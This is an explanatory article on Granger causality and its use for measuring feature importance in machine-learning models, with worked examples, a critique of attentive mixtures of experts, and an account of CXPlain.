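# Granger causality as a measure of feature importance in machine-learning models

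## Granger causality and feature importance

Granger causality is a relation between quantities measured repeatedly over time, such as interest rates, river levels or the electrical activity of brain regions. One quantity Granger-causes a second if its past values improve predictions of the second, even when all other available information is already taken into account. The British econometrician Clive Granger put the idea into testable form in 1969, building on a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and it later spread from economics to neuroscience and the earth sciences.

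Machine-learning researchers have borrowed Granger causality to measure feature importance, which is how much each input (or "feature") matters to a trained model's prediction. Granger's idea suggests measuring this by removing the input and seeing how much worse the prediction gets. Because the method has "causality" in its name, it is easy to read more into the result than a prediction error can support.

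### Granger's definition

The definition in Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, starts from an ideal forecaster. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let U − X be the same information without the series X. Write σ²(Y | U) for the variance of the error that the best possible forecast of Y makes when it uses U. Then X causes Y if

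σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

If the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged, so that each series helps to predict the other, there is feedback between them.

Granger's definition depends on two conditions. First, the cause must precede its effect. Only past values of X count, and Granger assumed that the future cannot cause the past. Second, the available information must contain every relevant variable. Granger called the use of U "completely unreal" and replaced it with a finite set of recorded series, so causality holds only relative to that set. If a relevant series is missing, X can falsely appear to cause Y. The most familiar case is when an unobserved variable drives both.

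The theory also applies only to series with some randomness. Suppose one series grows by a fixed amount at every step and another grows in proportion to it. The past of either series then predicts the first one exactly. Granger saw no way to decide whether the second causes the first, so he excluded such deterministic series.

Using error variance as the criterion also limits what Granger causality can detect. If the past of X affects only the spread of Y and not its mean, the best forecast of Y is the same with or without X, and so is the variance of its error, even though X carries information about Y. Granger suggested "causality in mean" as a better name for what the variance criterion detects.

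### The test with two forecasting models

Nobody can forecast from all the information in the universe. The working version, as Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, describe it, is to remove some variables from a forecasting model and check whether the forecasts get worse. For two series this takes two regressions. The reduced model predicts Y from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + u(t)

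The full model adds the past of X:

Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′ₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_qX(t−q) + v(t)

Here u and v are the residual errors. The analyst fits each model separately by least squares, so the coefficients on Y's past may differ between the two, and the reduced model can use its remaining predictors to make up for the loss of X. The null hypothesis of the usual significance test is that all the b coefficients are zero. The F-statistic is the drop in squared error per added coefficient, divided by the full model's squared error per residual degree of freedom. A large value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

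To measure the size of the effect, researchers mostly use a logarithm that goes back to the econometrician John Geweke's work of 1982:

F(X→Y) = ln( var(u) / var(v) )

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) set out the properties of the log ratio in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. It is never negative, because the full model includes the reduced one as the case where the b coefficients are zero. In large samples its estimate follows a chi-squared distribution when X has no effect, which gives another significance test. If Y is a group of series, Geweke's extension replaces each variance with the determinant of the covariance matrix of the errors. Barnett and colleagues also proved that the log ratio is exactly twice the transfer entropy for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of X reduces uncertainty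 about the next value of Y beyond what Y's own past already does.

The log ratio is one of several conventions. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the relative increase in error variance, (var(u) − var(v)) / var(v). Machine-learning work tends to use the error increase, Δε, which is the error without an input minus the error with it.

The measure is guaranteed to be non-negative only on the data used to fit the models. On new data, the full model can forecast worse than the reduced one because its extra coefficients may have fitted noise. Granger intended the test as a real forecasting exercise on new data, and Hendry and Teräsvirta report that he was disappointed that economists mostly ran it on the data used for fitting. Anyone computing feature importance must also choose between training data and held-out data.

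### A worked example

Take a series Y that depends on its own last value and on the last value of X:

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1) + e(t)

Let X and e be independent series of random noise, each with mean 0, variance 1, and no dependence between time steps.

A forecaster who knows the past of both X and Y predicts 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1). The error is e(t), which has variance 1. For a forecaster who knows only Y's past, the best prediction is 0.5 Y(t−1), because Y's past carries no information about X(t−1). The error is then 0.4 X(t−1) + e(t), which has variance 0.4² × 1 + 1 = 1.16. The error increase is Δε = 0.16, and the log ratio is ln(1.16 / 1) ≈ 0.148. The relative increase is also 0.16, but only because the full model's error variance is 1. If e and X are Gaussian, the transfer entropy is half the log ratio, about 0.074.

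Although X Granger-causes Y, Y does not Granger-cause X. X is noise, so its own past does not help to predict it, and the error variance is 1. Adding Y's past leaves the error variance at 1, because Y's past contains information about earlier values of X but not about the next one. Both Δε and the log ratio are therefore 0.

These are averages over all time steps. At a single step, the full forecast can be worse than the reduced one. Suppose X(t−1) = 1 and e(t) = −0.5. The full forecast misses by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25, while the reduced forecast misses by only 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Δε is then −0.24. Knowing X made the forecast worse at that step because the noise happened to cancel X's contribution.

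### Seeing and doing

Economists often call Granger causality "predictive causality" because one variable can help predict another without affecting it. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the standard warning that when a third process drives two others, the test may indicate a causal link between those two even though manipulating one would not change the other. Barnett and colleagues defend the measure as practical and well defined, but accept that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously.

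The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a notation. Seeing means observing that X has the value x, and the probability of an outcome is then the ordinary conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x). Doing means intervening from outside to set X to x. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) writes the probability of the outcome if X were set to x throughout the population as P(Y = y | do(X = x)). A randomized experiment estimates this second probability.

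A variable can Granger-cause another without causing it. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009) gives the barometer as a stock example of something that regularly accompanies rain but does not cause it. A falling reading today improves the forecast for tomorrow, so the barometer Granger-causes rain in a data set without air pressure, even though turning the needle by hand does not bring rain.

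In the worked example, if the equation describes a real mechanism, setting X(t−1) to a shifts the average of Y(t) by 0.4a, exactly as observing that value would. Neither 0.16 nor 0.148 is evidence that the equation describes a real mechanism. Pearl calls a concept associational if the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to define it, and causal if it is not. Both error variances in Granger's comparison come from the joint distribution. The order of time adds something, since it rules out the case in which the later event produced the earlier one, but it does not rule out a common cause. The gap between prediction and intervention would be much smaller if the information contained every relevant variable, but no data set is guaranteed to contain them all.

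### Taking an input away from a trained model

Applying the comparison to machine learning requires a target model, which is the trained model whose predictions someone wants to explain. Its inputs may be past values of a series, but they may also have no time order, like the columns of a medical record or the pixels of an image. A local score, such as the −0.24 above, measures how much an input mattered to one prediction, while a global score, such as the 0.16, measures how much it mattered across a whole data set. An input can be decisive for a few cases and still have a small global score.

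An economist who drops a series fits a new regression without it. Removal by retraining does the same for a machine-learning model by training another predictor without the input. This takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Removal by masking takes less, because it leaves the target model unchanged and replaces the input with zero, its mean or a value sampled from other cases. Only retraining reproduces Granger's comparison of the best forecast with the input and the best forecast without it.

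Granger causality and feature importance can disagree, even in the small example. Suppose the target model receives the last two values of both series and has learned the correct weights, which are 0.5 on Y(t−1), 0.4 on X(t−1) and zero on the older values.

| Input removed | Way of removing it | Δε |
|---|---|---|
| X(t−1) | masking with the mean | 0.16 |
| X(t−1) | masking with a randomly sampled value | 0.32 |
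| X(t−1) | retraining | 0.16 |
| Y(t−1) | masking with the mean | 0.39 |
| Y(t−1) | retraining | 0.25 |

Masking X(t−1) with a random value doubles its score, because the forecast loses the correct value and also picks up noise from the random one. The gap for Y(t−1) has another cause, since the retrained predictor can partly reconstruct the missing value from Y(t−2) and X(t−2), while the masked model still gives both a weight of zero. The score of 0.39 for Y(t−1) measures how much this particular model relies on it, and the score of 0.25 measures how much worse any good predictor would do without it.

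Most of the better-known importance methods leave the true outcome aside and look only at how the model's output responds:

- LIME, in the account of Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, makes many altered copies of one case, for instance by zeroing out some features, and records the target model's output on each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the simple model serves as the explanation.
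- Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, they average the change in output that an input makes when it joins the others, over every order in which the inputs could join. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or approximate these values for single predictions.
- Gradient attribution takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. For images this gives a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would move the score of a class the most.

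The gradient for X(t−1) in the example is 0.4 at every step. If the variance of X were 4 instead of 1, the gradient would still be 0.4, but Δε would rise from 0.16 to 0.64. The gradient describes the model's sensitivity to the input, while Δε, the increase in error, also depends on how much the input varies in the data.

Researchers often compare importance scores with the deletion test. They rank the inputs by importance, mask the top-ranked ones and measure how much the model's output changes. A large change after a few deletions counts in favour of the ranking. However, a masked case may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change can come from how unusual the case is. A test that masks inputs with zeros also favours methods that compute their scores the same way.

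Masking is an intervention on the model, since the experimenter sets an input to a chosen value. Moraffah and colleagues write that traditional interpretability methods consider only correlations and so cannot estimate how altering a feature would change the predictions. That seems too strong, since by their own description LIME alters features and records the model's output. Their objection is stronger for real-world outcomes than for the model's predictions. By contrast, some designers of explanation methods hold that a trained model automatically meets Granger's two conditions.

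An importance score may therefore be used to support three different claims: that the input helps to predict the data, that the trained model uses it, or that changing it would change the outcome in the world. Consider a rain forecaster with two barometers that always agree. Either barometer helps to predict rain on its own but adds nothing when the other is available, so retraining without it does not reduce accuracy. The trained model may still take all its information from the left-hand barometer, in which case masking that one ruins the forecast and masking the right-hand one has no effect. Changing either barometer's reading would not change the weather, but establishing this requires an experiment or prior knowledge of how barometers work, since masking and retraining cannot show it.

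## Attentive mixtures of experts, a network trained to report its own feature importance

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all start from an already trained model. Schwab, Miladinović and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, instead designed a neural network that outputs importance scores together with its prediction. The network learns these scores from the error increase in Granger's comparison. The three researchers, all at ETH Zurich, described the connection between Granger causality and feature importance as previously unreported. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. Schwab and Karlen also built a version that can explain any predictor.

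An attentive mixture of experts (AME) combines smaller networks, called experts, by adding their outputs together with different weights. It sets these weights using attention, a mechanism that recomputes them for every new case. If the weights match the importance of the inputs, they provide an explanation with almost no extra computation.

### One expert for each input

An attentive mixture of experts (AME) has one expert for each input, or for each group of related inputs. Expert i receives only its own input xᵢ. It produces a contribution cᵢ to the prediction and a hidden state hᵢ, a list of numbers that summarises xᵢ. The network joins the hidden states and contributions of all p experts into one list, h_all.

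Every expert also has a gate, a small network that reads h_all and sets the expert's weight aᵢ. The prediction is the weighted sum

y = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ.

To compute the weights, gate i transforms h_all into a vector uᵢ and takes the dot product with a context vector sᵢ, which starts out random and changes during training. A softmax function then turns the p dot products into positive weights that add up to 1:

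aᵢ = exp(uᵢ·sᵢ) / (exp(u₁·s₁) + … + exp(uₚ·sₚ)).

The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives this formula. Schwab and colleagues printed a version with sᵢ in every term of the denominator, which is probably a misprint because its weights would not generally add up to 1.

The experts are separate so that each contribution cᵢ can depend only on xᵢ. The weight aᵢ, however, can depend on any input, because every gate uses the hidden states of all the experts. Schwab and colleagues concluded that no information can leak between inputs and that aᵢ can "safely be interpreted" as the importance of xᵢ. They are right about the contributions, but interpreting the weights this way is less safe.

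### Why attention need not match importance

Training an AME only for accurate predictions does not ensure that its weights reflect importance, because the prediction depends only on the products aᵢcᵢ. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with contributions of 1 and 9 give a prediction of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, as do equal weights of 0.5 with contributions of 1.8 each. The two networks are equally accurate, but if their weights are read as importance scores, one input is nine times as important as the other in the first network and equally important in the second.

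The gates can also collapse, giving one expert a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Schwab and colleagues warned of this and then observed it in one of their experiments.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two 2019 studies that found similar problems with attention in language models. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention words often changed the output little, while removing low-attention words sometimes ruined it.

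In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) simulated electrical recordings of the brain and trained a network to infer four physiological parameters of the simulation from seven summary statistics of the signal. A learned gate multiplied each statistic by a weight between 0 and 1. The researchers compared this method directly with retraining the whole system without each statistic in turn.

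Leaving out total signal power lowered the average R², which measures how closely the estimates followed the true parameters, by 0.210. That was about five times the drop for any other statistic. Yet total signal power ranked last or second to last by gate score, which is the gate's weight multiplied by the size of the statistic. Over nine training runs, the rank correlation between the gate scores and the drops in R² averaged −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for gates whose weights had to add up to 1. With the weights alone, the correlations were weaker but still negative, at −0.30 and −0.21. Poor accuracy does not explain the mismatch, since R² was 0.791 without gates and 0.792 with independent gates.

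Deshmukh and colleagues showed that an accurate network can have consistent, plausible-looking gates that are badly wrong about importance. They studied one simulated system with seven inputs, so their result does not establish that gates usually rank inputs backwards. They also did not use a Granger-causal loss, so they did not test Schwab's remedy for the problem.

### The Granger-causal loss

The remedy is to measure the error increase for every expert during training and to penalise the gates for departing from it. Schwab and colleagues add p + 1 auxiliary predictors to the network. One of them receives the hidden states of all the experts, and each of the others receives the hidden states of all experts but one. They train together with the AME, and each has its own error: absolute error when the outcome is a number, log loss when it is a class. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm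 of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct class. For each case, the error increase for expert i is

Δεᵢ = ε(without expert i) − ε(with all experts).

This is close to removal by retraining, since one auxiliary predictor never receives the output of expert i. It takes less computation because all the auxiliary predictors share the same experts. Sharing also makes the result specific to this network. If expert i discards useful information from xᵢ, no auxiliary predictor can recover it, and Δεᵢ will be smaller than the true predictive value of the input.

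Dividing by the total turns the error increases into target shares:

ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / (Δε₁ + … + Δεₚ).

The Granger-causal loss is the average distance between the target shares and the gates' weights. Schwab and colleagues suggest measuring this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single case is the sum over all experts of ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ/aᵢ). The divergence is zero if the weights equal the shares. With two experts, target shares of 0.5 each and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51. It grows without limit as the weight of an expert with a target share above zero approaches zero, so the loss strongly discourages collapse whenever more than one expert is useful.

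The total loss combines this penalty with the ordinary prediction loss:

L = (1 − α) L_main + α L_Granger.

At α = 0 the result is plain attention. At α = 1 the accuracy of the AME's own prediction no longer counts.

The division can produce invalid shares for single cases, where an error increase can be negative. Take the forecasting example from the introduction, Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.4 X(t−1) + e(t), at a step where Y(t−1) = 3, X(t−1) = 1 and e(t) = −0.5. The outcome is 1.4. The full forecast is 1.9, the forecast without X is 1.5 and the forecast without Y's past is 0.4, so the absolute errors are 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. The error increase is −0.4 for X and 0.5 for Y's past. These sum to 0.1, so the target shares are −4 and 5. Attention weights cannot match these shares, and the KL divergence is undefined for negative shares. An implementation needs a further rule, such as setting negative increases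 to zero, and the choice of rule affects the scores.

Anyone with labelled test data can compute the loss on it. Schwab and colleagues propose using this test loss to measure how far to trust the importance scores on new cases, and LIME and SHAP provide no such measure. However, the loss only measures how well the gates reproduce the target shares. If the auxiliary predictors are poor, the targets will be poor too, and the gates can still reproduce them perfectly.

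Later work on language models also checks attention against the measured effects of removing parts of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) leaves the attention weights unchanged and fits a second model that uses them to predict these effects. Its stated limitation is that attention weights miss the effects of interactions between parts of the input.

### Inputs that are useful only together

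Schwab and colleagues say that their error increase "naturally resolves" such interactions, because two inputs that improve the prediction together receive equal credit. The standard test case is exclusive or (XOR). Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

A predictor given both inputs predicts y exactly, so its log loss is 0. Given only x₁ or only x₂, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best predictor assigns each class a probability of one half and has a log loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Removing either input therefore increases the error by 0.693, and each input's target share is one half. The claim holds here for every case as well as on average.

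Inputs with a joint effect do not always receive equal credit. With two inputs, the difference Δε₁ − Δε₂ equals the error of a predictor that has only x₂ minus the error of a predictor that has only x₁, so credit is equal only if the two inputs predict equally well on their own. XOR meets this condition because each input is useless alone.

If x₂ is instead 1 in 90% of cases and x₁ remains a fair coin, computing y still takes both inputs. But someone who knows only x₁ can usually predict y correctly by assuming that x₂ is 1, so losing x₂ raises the prediction error by only 0.325 on average, compared with 0.693 for losing x₁. The shares of credit also vary by case: x₁ gets 87% when x₂ is 1, but only 23% when x₂ is 0. These shares are a reasonable measure of how much each input improved the prediction in that case, but they do not credit the two inputs equally.

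Even in the symmetric case, joint effects distort the comparison with other inputs. If we add a third fair coin, x₃, and the task is to predict both x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃, removing any one of the three inputs raises the log loss by 0.693, so each gets a third of the credit. The procedure counts the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ twice, giving them two thirds of the credit together, although they resolve only one coin toss's worth of uncertainty, the same amount as x₃.

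Shapley values applied to log loss avoid the double count. Adding the first of x₁ and x₂ doesn't reduce the loss, and adding the second reduces it by 0.693, so each averages 0.347 over all possible orders. The shares are then 25%, 25% and 50%. When two inputs are identical, leaving out one at a time undercounts instead, giving both zero importance.

Leaving out one input at a time saves computation. An AME needs one auxiliary predictor per input plus one for the full set, whereas exact Shapley values based on retraining need a model for every subset of the inputs. For six inputs, that means 7 auxiliary predictors instead of 64 models, and for 100 inputs, 101 instead of about 10³⁰. Schwab and colleagues call this a change from factorial to linear. The number of orders in which the inputs can arrive is factorial, but the number of subsets grows more slowly, doubling with each new input. "Linear"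 describes the number of auxiliary predictors, not the total computation, because each predictor also receives more hidden states as the number of inputs grows.

They attribute the saving to a change of definition, from contribution to the model's output to reduction of its error, but that does not seem right. Shapley values for the error, as above, still require every subset, while leaving out inputs one at a time and recording the change in output takes a linear number of steps. The saving comes from ignoring all the other subsets, which also causes the double count in the three-coin example. In practice, SHAP also avoids training a model for every subset, by approximating the values from a sample of altered inputs.

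### Information that passes through the gates

XOR also shows a conflict between an AME's two tasks. If both gates output exactly their target share of 0.5, the prediction is 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂, where c₁ depends only on x₁ and c₂ only on x₂. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) then add up to the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If a positive output stands for y = 1, XOR requires both outputs in the first pair to be negative and both in the second to be positive, which is impossible because the totals would differ. An AME with perfect importance scores therefore cannot learn XOR. Its log loss cannot fall below 0.693, the level of a coin toss, although the auxiliary predictor that sees all the hidden states can solve the problem.

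An AME can get around this by passing the answer through its gates. Suppose that the two experts ignore their inputs and always contribute 500 and −500. The gates read both hidden states, so they can compute XOR themselves. If they output weights of 0.51 and 0.49 when the answer is 1, and the reverse when it is 0, the prediction is 10 or −10, and the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the right answer. The weights are within 0.01 of their targets, and the Granger-causal loss is about 0.0002. The contributions carry no information, because only the small difference between the weights determines the answer. The architecture and the loss both permit this constructed solution, although no one has observed it in a trained AME.

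Related networks do behave in this way. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that jointly train a predictor and a selector, which chooses the inputs the predictor receives. They proved that the selector can compute the answer from the full input and encode it in its choice of inputs. On images of handwritten digits, one such method reached 96% accuracy with a single visible pixel per image. Although the value of one pixel cannot identify a digit, the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position.

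Jethani and colleagues also proved that these methods can omit an input whose only role is to determine which other inputs matter. In their example, a patient with chest pain is tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value makes heart imaging the more informative test, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to choose which test to pass to the predictor, yet leave troponin out of the explanation. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to inputs that change the probability of the outcome when they cross a threshold, such as from negative to positive.

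The Granger-causal loss offers some protection that these methods lack. The auxiliary predictors do not receive the gates' weights, so a code in the weights cannot alter the target shares. Removing the troponin expert would raise the error of its auxiliary predictor, so troponin would get a share of the credit. This makes the scores a more reliable measure of which inputs help to predict the outcome, but not an account of how the AME reached its prediction, because the target shares come from the auxiliary predictors and the prediction comes from the gates and contributions. *Interpretability and Explainability* likewise describes the relationship between predictions and explanations as "more opaque" in AMEs than in the comparable designs it reviews.

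### Handwritten digits

Schwab and colleagues tested AMEs on three tasks. The first used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to distinguish 8s from 3s and had each method rank the pixels of an 8 by importance. Then they masked the top-ranked pixels, as in a deletion test. Without the strokes that close its left side, an 8 looks like a 3, so a good method should rank those strokes highest.

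Computing the scores took 3 seconds of processor time with an AME, 982 seconds with SHAP and 2,063 seconds with LIME. An AME is faster because it produces its scores in the same pass as its prediction, while LIME and SHAP need to run the model many times for each image. The 3 seconds do not include the additional work of training the auxiliary predictors. An AME also requires a special architecture, so it cannot be used to explain an existing network.

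Schwab and colleagues also used the digits to check whether the Granger-causal loss indicates the quality of the scores. They trained several AMEs and found that AMEs with a lower loss on test data also gave better importance estimates, as measured by the deletion test. This is stronger evidence than the agreement between weights and target shares, because the deletion test does not use the shares.

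### Demand for prescriptions in England

The second task was a time-series forecast of demand for prescriptions at doctors' practices in England, with 1,891 practices in the test set. Schwab and colleagues divided the inputs into six groups, one of which held the practice's past prescription revenue, and gave each group its own expert. Each importance score therefore applies to a whole group and does not show which past month mattered.

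The gates' weights had an r² of 0.84 with the target shares when trained with the Granger-causal loss, and 0.19 without it. Plain attention thus missed most of the variation in how much each input helped the auxiliary predictors. The 0.84 measures how well the gates learned their training targets, but not whether those targets are a good definition of importance. LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method that traces differences from a reference input through the network) agreed less well with the target shares, but they define importance differently and were not trained on them. Schwab and colleagues themselves call their method's advantage on this measure unsurprising.

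The comparison with SHAP is even weaker, because it used only 5 altered samples, too few to judge the quality of SHAP's scores. The number was kept low because SHAP was so slow on this task that 100 samples would have taken an estimated nine months of processor time. That is good evidence that SHAP was impractical for this experiment.

The better explanations came with slightly worse forecasts. SMAPE, the error measure, averages the size of each error as a percentage of the average size of the actual and predicted values.

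| Forecasting model | SMAPE |
|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 32.79% |
| AME without the Granger-causal loss | 33.08% |
| AME with the Granger-causal loss | 33.85% |

The mixture architecture accounts for 0.29 percentage points of the difference from the recurrent network, and the additional loss for another 0.77. Schwab and colleagues suspect that the two losses pull the shared parameters in different directions. The XOR example suggests another possible cause, since gates that stay close to their target shares have less freedom to combine inputs.

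They also trained AMEs with values of α from 0 to 1, repeating each setting 35 times. At α ≈ 0.05, the gates already achieved roughly 80% of the possible improvement in matching the shares, and the forecasts lost little accuracy.

### Genes that distinguish cancers

For the third task, Schwab and colleagues used gene-activity measurements from 801 people with breast, kidney, colon, lung or prostate cancer. The network had to identify the type of cancer from 100 genes, each with its own expert. The researchers then searched the medical literature for reported links between the cancers and the ten genes that each method ranked highest.

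| Method | Top 10 genes with support in the literature | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AME with the Granger-causal loss | 10 | 3 |
| Random forest | 10 | 12 |
| SHAP | 8 | 6,119 |
| LIME | 8 | 80 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 6 |
| AME without the Granger-causal loss | 2 | 3 |

The AME scored only 2 out of 10 without the loss because its gates collapsed. It gave all its weight to one gene for each cancer, so only five genes had a score above zero and at most five places in its top ten were meaningful. The loss clearly prevented this collapse, but it is less clear whether it identifies important genes better than existing methods do. A random forest, a collection of decision trees with its own long-established importance measure, also scored 10 out of 10.

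The literature search is not strong evidence either. Schwab and colleagues did it themselves, and people who know which method chose a gene may judge borderline publications more generously. The comparison also doesn't include ten genes picked at random, which could easily reach a high count too if many of the 100 genes have some published link to one of these cancers.

The loss reduced the AME's average error from 4.86% to 2.16%, whereas it had increased error in the prescription task. Accuracy improved because the network could again use many genes. A plain neural network still did better, with an average error of 1.10%. The difference between the two networks is fewer than two of the 161 people in the test set per run, though it is an average over 35 runs.

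A published link between a gene and a cancer also does not show what would happen if someone changed the gene's activity. A classifier can tell kidney tumours from breast tumours by genes that are simply more active in kidney tissue, even if those genes play no part in the disease. Schwab and colleagues mostly limited their claims to prediction, writing of "predictive associations". Later descriptions make causal claims. For example, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) write in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* that minimising a loss of this form helps to pinpoint the causal effects of the inputs on the outputs.

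The paper's own hiring example shows why that claim is too strong. In it, a model favours degrees from prestigious universities because many successful employees have one, although skill is what matters for the job. If the data contain no measure of skill, the degree improves the predictions just as a barometer does, and the Granger-causal loss trains the gates to give the degree a large weight.

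## CXPlain, a second model trained to explain the first

An attentive mixture of experts (AME) explains only its own predictions. Schwab and Karlen (2019) removed this restriction in *CXPlain*. They left the target model unchanged and trained a separate neural network, the explanation model, to predict how much each input matters to the target model. CXPlain needs only the target model's outputs, so the target can be a neural network, a random forest or any other predictive model.

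CXPlain also removes inputs by masking them, whereas the auxiliary predictors of an AME come close to retraining without them. CXPlain's scores therefore measure how much the particular model being explained relies on an input.

### From masked inputs to shares

For each training case with a known outcome, CXPlain runs the target model on the complete case and then with each input masked in turn. It uses the losses to compute how much masking each input increases the error, then divides the increases by their total to give each input a share ωᵢ, as in an AME.

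Schwab and Karlen allow masking an input with its mean, or with zero if zero has no special meaning in the data. They add that sampling replacements from the input's distribution could be more principled.

Suppose a classifier with three inputs gives the true class a probability of 0.9.

| Input masked | Probability of the true class | Log loss | Δε | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.105 | | |
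| Input 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.83 |
| Input 2 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.118 | 0.17 |
| Input 3 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |

The model relies mostly on input 1 for this prediction, a little on input 2 and not at all on input 3.

Dividing by the total discards the size of the effect. If masking input 1 lowered the probability only to 0.899 and masking the others changed nothing, the error increase for input 1 would be about 0.001, but its share would still be 1. A user who sees only the shares cannot distinguish this case from one where the whole prediction depends on input 1.

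### Training without labels for new cases

Computing a share requires the true outcome, which is not yet known for a new case, so CXPlain uses an explanation model. This model receives only the inputs and outputs p scores, one per input, through a softmax function. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the shares and the scores, as in the AME. Once trained, the explanation model produces all the scores in a single pass, without a label or any further run of the target model. Schwab and Karlen point out that the shares themselves can serve as the explanation when labels are available, for instance during model development.

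The only part of the KL divergence loss that depends on the scores is −(ω₁ ln a₁ + … + ωₚ ln aₚ), where aᵢ is the score of input i. Its average over all the outcomes that can occur with the same inputs is smallest when each score equals that input's average share. A well-trained explanation model therefore estimates the share an input is expected to have before anyone knows the outcome. With limited training data, it will also average over similar cases, so it may miss what is peculiar to a single case.

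Computing the shares for N training cases takes N(p + 1) runs of the target model, because each case is run once complete and once with each of its p inputs masked. Masking a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels one pixel at a time would take 50,177 runs. Schwab and Karlen instead masked square blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which left 196 inputs and 197 runs. Grouping also helps because a classifier's output hardly changes when a single pixel is masked.

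In the CXPlain experiments, LIME and SHAP ran the target model on 10,000 altered copies of each image they explained. Preparing a training image for CXPlain took only 197 runs, so preparing N of them takes about as many runs as explaining N/50 images with LIME. Training the explanation model took another six minutes for the photographs and eight for the handwritten digits, which is worthwhile for anyone with many cases to explain. Much of the saving, however, comes from using fewer masked copies, since computing the shares directly for a labelled image takes the same 197 runs and needs no explanation model.

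After training, the explanation model produces scores in a single pass without running the target model, so its scores go out of date when the target changes. Updating the target therefore means recomputing the shares and retraining the explanation model.

### Negative shares

Masking an input can improve a prediction. Suppose masking input 3 in the example raises the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.95. The log loss falls to 0.051, so Δε₃ is −0.054. The three changes in error add up to 0.652, and the shares are 0.90, 0.18 and −0.08. As with the AME, the KL divergence is undefined when a share is negative.

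Schwab and Karlen state that the shares lie between 0 and 1 but give no rule that would keep them there. Several are possible, and they lead to different training targets:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative error increases to zero, then divide | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Divide, then set negative shares to zero | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Take absolute values, then divide | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

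Setting negative increases to zero before dividing is the most defensible of these options, although it hides the fact that input 3 made the prediction worse. Setting them to zero after dividing leaves shares that add up to 1.08. Taking absolute values gives input 3 credit for making the prediction worse.

The case where no input has a positive error increase is more awkward. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes and its outputs are those in the first table, but the other class is correct. The true class then has a probability of 0.1 with all inputs, and of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are masked in turn. The error increases are −1.609, −0.693 and 0. Dividing them by their sum, which is also negative, gives shares of 0.70, 0.30 and 0. These look valid, but they don't show that inputs 1 and 2 lowered the probability of the true class. If the negative increases are first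 set to zero, their sum is zero and the shares are undefined.

Such cases matter little for a classifier that is almost always right, but they matter more for a model like the one in Schwab and Karlen's test on short messages, which was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Do Granger's conditions hold for a trained model?

Granger required that a cause precede its effect and that the available information contain every relevant variable. Schwab and Karlen accept that neither condition can generally be verified from observational data. They argue that both are known in advance to hold for a trained model, because the inputs always come before the output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else influences it.

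This is right as a claim about the model's output, and it is an advantage over economics or neuroscience. Anyone who runs a model has a complete list of its inputs, whereas an economist never has a complete list of what moves interest rates. But CXPlain computes its score from the error, which depends on the true label as well as the output. In the two-class example, changing the correct class leaves the inputs, the model and all four outputs the same, yet the error increases change sign and the shares move from 0.83 and 0.17 to 0.70 and 0.30.

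Neither condition is guaranteed to hold for the label. What an applicant will earn or whether a patient will recover depends on many things that no data set records. What the label describes can also come before the features, as when a gorilla is present before the camera records any pixels.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) blurs this distinction by describing CXPlain's score, in one sentence, as both an input's causal contribution to the model's output and a decrease in error. *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) goes further and claims that the inputs contain everything relevant for predicting the target and precede it. Yet it tests its method on handwritten digits and photographs, where the target (the digit the writer intended or the object photographed) came before the image.

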